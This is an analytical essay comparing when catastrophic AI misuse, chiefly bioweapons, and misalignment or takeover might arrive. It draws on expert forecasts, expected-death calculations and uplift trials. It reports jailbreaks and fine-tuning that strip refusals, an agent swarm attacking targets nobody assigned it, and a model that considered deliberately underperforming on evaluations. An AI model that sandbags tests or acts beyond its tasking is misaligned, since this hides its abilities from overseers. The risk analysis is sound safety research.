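All of this assumes that the two dangers develop separately, which is false if alignment work raises the risk of misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. They have in mind an AGI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work, so the people it obeys could use it to dominate everyone else.

A would-be dictator would get little from a badly misaligned AGI, because he couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan. Alignment removes that obstacle. The paper examines several techniques that do so:

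- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use their preferences to train the model. Constitutional AI is similar, but an AI gives the feedback. Both methods usually aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and the first two qualities also make a model more useful to an attacker.
- Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. The same technique can make a model more honest or less honest.
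- Corrigibility means that people can correct an AI's goals from outside. Someone with bad intentions can then correct them too.

Alignment training also teaches models to refuse, and a model that perfectly followed a well-meaning developer's intent would turn the attacker away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that users keep finding ways around refusals and that a tiny amount of further training can remove them. They also argue that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous in the first place. Refusals offer little protection against a model's developers, or a government that coerces them, because developers can retrain the model, as can anyone if its weights are open.

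How alignment affects the timing depends on how capable the AI is. For a chatbot that advises an attacker, alignment has probably already had most of its effect. Companies have already trained their models to follow instructions, which customers will pay for whether or not it helps with safety, and slightly better obedience would add little. For AGI, alignment could decide the order. If alignment fails, nobody can reliably use AGI to seize power, and the first danger is takeover by the AGI itself. If it succeeds, the first danger is misuse by the people who control the AGI, and takeover by the AGI may never become a danger.

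Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inevitable. In principle, developers could align an AGI with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave nobody outside the group to exploit. But somebody could later retrain the system to serve a smaller group. Another possibility is static alignment, in which an AI shares people's current goals but doesn't follow every later change. Such an AI would be a poor tool for a long conspiracy, but it may become misaligned as people's goals change. An AI with limited goals might also be fairly safe even if imperfectly aligned, because it would have less use for enormous power. Their example of a limited goal is to have fun tonight, as opposed to maximising pleasure without end.

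An AGI could also resist misuse on its own, if its developers gave it that goal and the goal was stable. Barak, in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, doubts that society should depend on this. He argues that a model in a classified government facility would usually know too little about the outside world to tell whether it was helping with an illegitimate seizure of power. He also doesn't want to give AIs the autonomy they would need to prevent such a seizure.

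Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find robustness research more promising. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it could block jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developers had chosen its goals badly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour control methods, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, and policies such as independent risk assessments, liability for harm and checks on customers. Reducing the race between developers should also help with both misuse and misalignment.

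They call their conclusions about particular techniques speculative, and they examined only a few. But if robustness research works as they hope, it would delay misuse without bringing misalignment forward, while research that makes models more obedient, which is also called AI safety, could bring misuse forward.

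## Expert estimates of size and timing

Theory can explain why catastrophic misuse might come before catastrophic misalignment, or the reverse, but not when either would happen or how large it would be. The only evidence on timing and size is the guesses of well-informed people. Researchers have collected quite a few of these, but most cover just one of the two dangers, and their definitions of a catastrophe range from 50 deaths to the death of everyone.

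### Misuse

The most careful forecasts of misuse concern biological attack. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people who have done well in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026.

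*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reports that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

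Most of the forecasters were wrong by at least five years about something that was only months away. If the two dangers are two or three years apart, an error that large could easily hide which comes first. By the experts' own answers, the 1.5% figure should now apply unless safeguards have lowered it. But nobody has been able to check that figure, and doing well on a test doesn't show that an AI can help a novice in a laboratory.

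The experts also put the yearly risk at 1.25% in a world where AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, but an open-weight model with the same ability would undo part of that reduction.

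Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers 77 forecasters whose median for a large outbreak was also 0.3%. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. They had also predicted the result of a controlled trial of AI help with laboratory work, and those who came closest gave a lower median risk of an outbreak, 0.18%. Many had overestimated how much the AI would help. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

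Righetti also estimates deaths. He imagines AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that without new safeguards, the chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and his 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, his central figure would be 50,000.

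Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave slightly lower estimates of 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates are similar, but it helped run his survey, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, rising to 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That averages about 0.15% a year until 2030, 0.34% a year from 2030 to 2050, and under 0.05% a year after that, which suggests the danger would decline after 2050.

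The experts expected the danger to peak before 2050 and then mostly go away. The superforecasters' figures of 0.25%, 1.5% and 4% imply a much smaller yearly risk that doubles after 2030 and barely falls after 2050. Both groups were forecasting engineered pathogens of every kind, with or without AI, and they finished before ChatGPT came out.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack will happen. A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, described some of the paper's reasoning in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He expects the attackers to use a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

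If he is right about the kind of model, the date of the first attack depends more on when a badly protected model becomes dangerous than on when the best models do. The center's threshold is far lower than the others. Misuse could cross it years before causing an epidemic like those in the forecasts above, and so could a misaligned AI agent, by doing a billion dollars' worth of damage to computer networks.

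### Misalignment

No study of AI takeover is as detailed as the ones on epidemics, so many of the estimates come from individuals. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives guesses that depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. He rates the risk from AIs that triple its speed as "roughly as bad as 0.25% of AI takeover". His figure rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs that fully automate the research, so that people no longer add much.

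These figures measure how bad the risks are, so they differ slightly from probabilities. Greenblatt means that he would accept a 0.25% chance of takeover to eliminate all the risks from AIs at the first level. Some of those risks may involve smaller harms, such as sabotaged safety research. The chance of a takeover could therefore be below 0.25%, and the chance of some serious harm could be well above it.

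Greenblatt also assumes that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, though it still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. He calls the numbers very uncertain. They have no dates, but anyone with a forecast of how fast AI will speed up research can add dates to them.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That wording would fit a probability of one in ten thousand or one in a million.

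Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was an internal reviewer of that report, gave a much more alarming number in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He called the risk from existing models low, so nearly all of the risk he estimated must come from later systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says other researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

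Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, disagrees with Hubinger in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He considers misuse the much more likely danger but gives no figures. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. The first argument is weak because an AI could understand what people value without caring about it. The second is better, but it assumes those other AIs are aligned.

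AI researchers disagree widely about the size of existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites estimates from 1,321 of them, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models given the same question mostly answered close to 10%. In 88% of their answers, the main cause was loss of control, and it was almost never malicious use. This fits the view that misalignment is the larger danger, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written.

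The nearest date comes from Amodei, who warned in September 2026 that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He was imagining a more capable version of a swarm that had already attacked targets nobody had told it to attack, with about the same degree of misalignment. He gave no probability, but his forecast is about misalignment, and its date is earlier than that of the 2028 epidemic the Forecasting Research Institute asked about.

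### The two dangers side by side

The best direct comparison is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts three times between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

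| | Without new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

The experts rated misuse only slightly higher than misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for misuse through weapons and cyberattacks ran from 15% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the two estimates came from partly different groups, and specialists may worry more about their own subject. They expected similar benefits from safeguards against either danger, which gives little reason to think that the risk of misuse will decline first.

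Twenty-one per cent over five years is about 4.6% a year, three times the Forecasting Research Institute's higher figure for an epidemic. One reason is that the category is much broader. It includes autonomous weapons and cyberattacks that cost large sums without killing anyone, and Amodei's swarm would count even if nobody died. Another reason is that the study relied on risk specialists, who tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

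Misalignment seems to become more likely relative to misuse as the death toll required for a catastrophe rises. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the deaths of about 800 million people. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts thought biological risks less likely to cause one than AI or nuclear weapons. The comparison is rough because the tournament did not separate AI misuse from misalignment. Still, misuse may well be more likely than misalignment to cause a disaster that kills a million people, but less likely to cause one that kills a billion.

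Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, bet on a narrower question about order, which was whether the first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3 would do so because of misuse or autonomy. ASL-3 is a set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic first activated in May 2025, mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The market had 21 traders and gave misuse a 90% chance.

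The traders were right, although the misuse market was slow to settle. Another market, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, paid out on 23 May 2025, just after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The creator of the misuse market waited because Anthropic had not yet determined whether that model had definitely crossed the threshold. In November the creator settled the market based on Claude Opus 4.5, which qualified much more clearly because of weapons risks, and saw nothing as clear on autonomy.

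This market was a bet on which of Anthropic's thresholds its models would cross first, and Anthropic decides where to set those thresholds. Under the market's final terms, a model qualified through autonomy only if it could automate AI research or do software tasks lasting two to eight hours. If Anthropic had set the software-task bar at half an hour, the market might have resolved the other way with the same models.

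### Converting the estimates into expected deaths

The table below puts the Forecasting Research Institute's and Greenblatt's figures into one unit by multiplying each chance by the number of deaths. This takes several assumptions:

- An epidemic kills 2.5 million people. This is Righetti's figure for epidemics started by lone attackers, applied here to every epidemic in the institute's forecast.
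- A takeover kills all eight billion people.
- Greenblatt's figures are plain probabilities of takeover, and AI spends one year at each of his levels.
- Nobody adds new safeguards against either danger.
- Every death counts equally, and people who would have been born later don't count.

| | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse: human-caused epidemic** | | | |
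| Before AI matches top virologists | 0.3% | 2.5 million | 7,500 |
| After AI matches them | 1.5% | 2.5 million | 37,500 |
| **Misalignment: takeover** | | | |
| AI triples the speed of AI research | 0.25% | 8 billion | 20 million |
| AI makes it ten times as fast | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million |
| AI fully automates it | 25% | 8 billion | 2 billion |

On these estimates, when AI triples the speed of research, a catastrophic epidemic is still six times as likely as a takeover, but the takeover accounts for more than 500 times as many expected deaths. Misalignment overtakes misuse in expected deaths before research triples in speed, and in probability somewhere between a threefold and a tenfold speedup.

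As in the earlier example with invented numbers, the crossovers differ because a takeover would kill more people than the epidemic, here 3,200 times as many. If the epidemic has a 1.5% chance, a takeover has more expected deaths once its chance exceeds about 0.0005%, or one in 213,000.

Uncertainty about misuse doesn't change the result much. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is the middle of a wide range of simulated outcomes, and multiplying his central estimates gives about 26,000. Even the top of his range, 305,000, is a sixty-fifth of the 20 million. For a much deadlier pathogen that kills 80 million people, the 2022 experts' 0.15% a year still gives only about 120,000 deaths a year.

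Uncertainty about takeover matters far more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, using the 800-million-death threshold. Over eight years, that is between 10,000 and 350,000 expected deaths a year, a range that includes the 37,500 for misuse. Those forecasts may include misuse, in which case the figures for misalignment alone would be lower. Someone who trusts the lowest forecast can reasonably think misuse is ahead on both measures.

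The same goes for existing models. If "very low" means one chance in ten thousand of a takeover that kills everyone, the expected deaths are 800,000, far more than from misuse. If it means one in a million, they are 8,000, fewer than from misuse. Whether the crossover in expected harm has already happened depends on which probability is closer to the truth. Nothing like a takeover has happened in a long history, which supports the forecasters who thought it least likely, but no AI in that history was capable of attempting one.

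The table also leaves out every kind of misuse except epidemics. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that catastrophic harm from AI is hard to estimate mainly because analysts can't list all the ways it could happen, and tend to imagine only what has happened before. The most important omission here is probably the use of AI to seize power. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries might be nearly as bad as an AI takeover. If misuse could cause something that bad, the factor of 3,200 would fall to nearly 1, and the two crossovers would come at about the same time.

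A smaller misalignment disaster can overtake misuse in probability before it does in expected harm. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, so $300 billion of damage from Amodei's swarm would count as 36,000 deaths. If the swarm had a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year (an invented number), it would be almost seven times as likely as the epidemic but would have only about a tenth of the expected harm. The usual claim that expected harm crosses over first therefore applies to takeover, but not to every loss of control.

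### The missing date

No survey, tournament or individual forecaster appears to have published a date for either crossover. The closest forecasts are for harm from AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. That forecast is of little help in judging which danger will be greater in 2028 or 2032.

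Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of the crossover. If the risk from misalignment rises smoothly between his first two levels, it reaches 1.5% when AI makes research about six times as fast. It would then equal the risk from misuse, provided that the misuse risk stays where it is and AI spends about a year at that level. If AI stayed at that level for three years, the yearly risk from misalignment would be only about 0.5%, and the crossover would come later. Estimating the calendar year of the crossover also requires a forecast of AI progress, and researchers disagree about how much AI speeds up research even now.

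The same method gives no useful answer for expected harm, because extending Greenblatt's curve down to 0.0005% produces a speed-up of less than one, meaning AI would slow research down. The method supports only the conclusion that, if his lowest figure is off by no more than a factor of a few hundred, misalignment becomes the greater danger in expected deaths before AI triples the speed of research.

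A survey could give a more precise answer by asking the same forecasters to estimate, for each year of the next decade, the chance that each danger kills at least a million people and the chance that it kills at least a billion. Using two thresholds would show the difference in size, and the yearly figures would show whether forecasters expect the risk from misuse to fall or only to be overtaken by the risk from misalignment. Given what happened with the virology test, the dates would still need a margin of error of at least five years.

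## Controlled trials of AI help with biological work

Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics depend on how much AI would help someone make a pathogen. Researchers can measure part of that help by giving an AI system to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing how well the two groups do on biological tasks.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use AI or a group that has only ordinary internet access. If the groups are large, random assignment should spread talent and experience about equally between them. The internet group shows how well people do without AI. Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that takes similar knowledge or skill. Experts then score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them.

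The proxy task also has to be easier than building a weapon. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a weapon tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In a trial with 77 people in each group, very likely nobody in either group would succeed. Researchers therefore need a task that a fair number of people can finish, and then have to infer from the results how much AI would help with the harder one.

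### Written plans, 2023 to 2025

RAND ran one of the first uplift trials in 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Thirty-six people in teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning a large biological attack. Some teams could use the internet and one of two language models, and the rest could use only the internet. Teams with one model produced slightly worse plans than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other produced slightly better ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. With a dozen teams split into three groups, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The models were also public versions that sometimes refused to help.

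OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about how to create a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more because they could judge the answers better, or because OpenAI gave them a version of the model that refused less.

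In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues call the uplift "notable" and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

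Amodei was probably thinking partly of this trial when he wrote that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. If so, he claimed more than the trial measured, because a grader's score for a plan isn't its probability of success. A plan that scores 60 may be no more likely to work than one that scores 30 if both contain a fatal mistake. In an earlier Anthropic trial with a weaker model, even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail.

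### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier laboratory trials had at most ten participants. The researchers assigned 77 people to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet.

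The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the scientists who scored their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI and five of the 76 without it did. The table gives the success rates from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

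| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the control group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

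Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, a somewhat lower chance of success, and the doubling that Amodei suggested, but not a tripling.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore suggests only that AI probably didn't make an enormous difference.

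A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), values it partly for establishing what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The internet group's 7% success rate is higher than one might expect from people with so little training. Even a perfect AI assistant could raise that rate only about fifteenfold on these tasks. The missing-piece argument, that a would-be attacker often lacks only expertise, is strongest when success without AI is close to impossible.

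### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested people on tasks that involved no laboratory work and got a very different result. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Only the second group was randomly assigned. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those working with AI could use several models from mid-2025 or slightly earlier.

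AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long design problem for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. About 90% of AI users did not indicate that the models' safeguards had been hard to get past.

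The essay *Novice Uplift?* objects that 17% is still a low score, that nobody did laboratory work, and that the one task that really tested dangerous ability gave the noisiest results. The low score is less reassuring than it sounds, because the questions were hard for specialists too. Experts without AI scored between 22% and 33% on three of the question sets, and novices with AI beat them on two of those. The lack of laboratory work is a better objection, because a person who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to do it.

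The models also often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the study may understate what a more skilful user could get from them. The result also means that, for work on paper, people are becoming less useful than the models.

### Biologists with doctorates

In 2026 Anthropic ran several trials with trained scientists to test whether its models could substitute for rare experts. It published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. These trials were much smaller than the laboratory trial but used much better AI.

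For its April system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists to write a full protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Each had 16 hours, and none had a background in weapons. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

Protocols by people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than the internet group's. Those by people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, in a trial that let people spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Opus 4.6 appeared to do worse than the older model, but averages from groups of ten are noisy. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and the best still had two critical failures. Mythos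 Preview also produced five protocols as an agent, without a biologist, and they averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as with one.

Anthropic also had people try to devise entire catastrophic scenarios, but it describes no comparison group for this work. Ten biologists each had up to 16 hours to do this with Mythos Preview. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. For the June system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. Every plan had critical gaps. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with Mythos 5 outperformed three with only the internet, which Anthropic calls significant uplift. With only three people in the comparison group, the trial gives little information about how large the uplift was.

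In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five if the six teams had finished in random order. Anthropic repeated the exercise for its September system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three non-specialist teams. The specialists were marginally ahead, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both small exercises suggest that the gap is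 now narrow, but they don't measure uplift, since every team had AI.

### Practical skill, materials and motivation

A model can put its knowledge into a written plan, but a person has to carry out the laboratory work. That takes what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells by sight. In the 2025 laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in AI, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

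Tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Growing cells supposedly depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet novices did better at it than at any other core task, and AI seemed to help most there. They did much worse at assembling DNA, even though part of that task is working out on a computer what to use.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out why. Poor hands-on skill seems to explain less of the failure than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for this task, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so as many as 41% of them succeeded. The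 models had often given bad advice, and the novices couldn't tell it was bad.

This weakens the case that practical skill is the main barrier, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. Those 29 were probably also more capable than the rest, so better advice might not raise everyone else's success rate to 41%.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. The internet group's success at growing cells supports their argument, but its 12% success rate at producing a harmless virus is evidence that inexperience is still a barrier. Both groups of critics work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They have shown that the barrier is lower than the trial's headline result suggests, but not that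 it is low.

The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, which is a separate obstacle. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to build and stock one without attracting attention. They also did the tasks separately and never had to make one product from start to finish. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology, where somebody still has to get equipment and materials, with hacking, where a model can find a weakness and exploit it directly. The teams who planned scenarios with Mythos 5 reported that it helped them least with acquisition and production.

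The trials also can't reproduce an attacker's motivation. Their participants worked for pay, and 25 of the 153 in the laboratory trial dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone set on mass murder might keep going for years or give up within weeks. A trial can help estimate only part of one factor in the formula for misuse risk, the chance of success with AI help, and it doesn't measure how many people would try.

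### Whether the trials are out of date

Many scientists believe that existing precautions against AI-assisted bioweapons are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for their view. AI companies and forecasters had inferred from models beating virologists on written tests that novices would gain a lot in the laboratory, but when the trial tested this, the gain was small enough to miss.

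The usual reply to the trial is that the models it tested are out of date. METR points out that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so its results were already dated when they appeared in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

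If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task had received good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12, roughly doubling the success rate. This is an upper estimate, for the reason given above, and producing the virus would still have stopped most people from finishing all three core tasks.

The reply is right about the models, but it can be made after every trial, and it assumes that better answers lead to better laboratory work, which the trial called into question. Bad advice also seems to persist on harder problems. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors, but those who didn't, a group that includes novices almost by definition, carried them forward.

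*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. But experts also expected the 2025 models to help more than they did in the trial.

The most reasonable guess is that current models would help novices in the laboratory by more than the 1.4 times estimated for mid-2025, but nobody knows how much more. Finding out requires running the trial again. METR's post proposes doing so about every six months, and adding a model to a trial already under way costs little. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still referred to such a trial as a future one.

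### What follows for the order

On this evidence, AI had not clearly made catastrophic misuse practical for ordinary novices by mid-2025. This suggests that biological misuse requires more capable AI than people inferred from written tests. If they were right about the level of ability needed for takeover, the gap between the two levels is smaller than they thought. The evidence is still consistent with misuse becoming possible at a lower level than takeover.

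Trained biologists may become able to cause a catastrophe with AI's help before novices do, because they can spot bad advice and already have laboratory skills. But there are far fewer of them, and Amodei argues that such people rarely want to kill anyone. The laboratory trial doesn't show how much AI would help them, because all its participants were novices, and Anthropic's trials with biologists went no further than written plans.

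Practical barriers also delay some dangers more than others. They slow down a terrorist who needs a laboratory, and would slow down a misaligned AI that had to recruit someone to work in one, but they don't slow down a swarm of AI agents that damages computer networks. If the difficulty of hands-on work is the obstacle to biological misuse, a serious loss of control online could come before the first AI-assisted epidemic, even though an AI takeover would come after it.

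No equivalent trial of AI takeover exists. Researchers can test whether a model will sabotage a task or break out of a restricted computer, but these tests cover only parts of a takeover and have no internet-only group for comparison. They also depend on the model's cooperation. Even in the biology tests, Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards sometimes considered refusing or deliberately underperforming. Anthropic judged that this made little difference to its conclusions about biology, but in a test of whether a model would try to seize power, a model that hid its abilities would make the result useless.

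According to METR, the laboratory trial led several people to lower their estimates of misuse risk somewhat. A future trial could raise them again. Estimates of takeover risk have had no such correction in either direction, so the two risks are hard to compare fairly.

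## How fast dangerous expertise and autonomous work have grown

Researchers measure whether AI has the expertise that a would-be attacker might lack. They also measure how well it works alone on long tasks, which is one of the abilities a takeover would need. If the missing-piece argument is right, AI should have gained the expertise while it was still poor at working alone, and that is roughly what happened. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as specialists on a test of practical virology, but it could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

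### Practical virology and chemistry

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it, a skill virologists mostly learn by doing lab work. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), but the same skills could be used for harmless or harmful work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works.

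Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced the test in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). They gave virologists questions matched to their specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. Many questions include images, but the images don't explain why people find the test hard, since virologists averaged only 21.1% on the 107 questions without them.

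About a year earlier, models had caught up with experts on more general questions. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that several models could answer more than 600 of its private chemistry and biology questions roughly as well as people with doctorates. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models were well ahead of that level in both subjects. They were up to 90% better at troubleshooting laboratory experiments than experts with doctorates.

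Depending on the test, models surpassed the experts between mid-2024 and April 2025. Neither date marks when a model could first help someone make a weapon, since novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. A newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. It is more relevant to the danger, but it still measures answers to questions rather than laboratory work.

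### How METR measures autonomy

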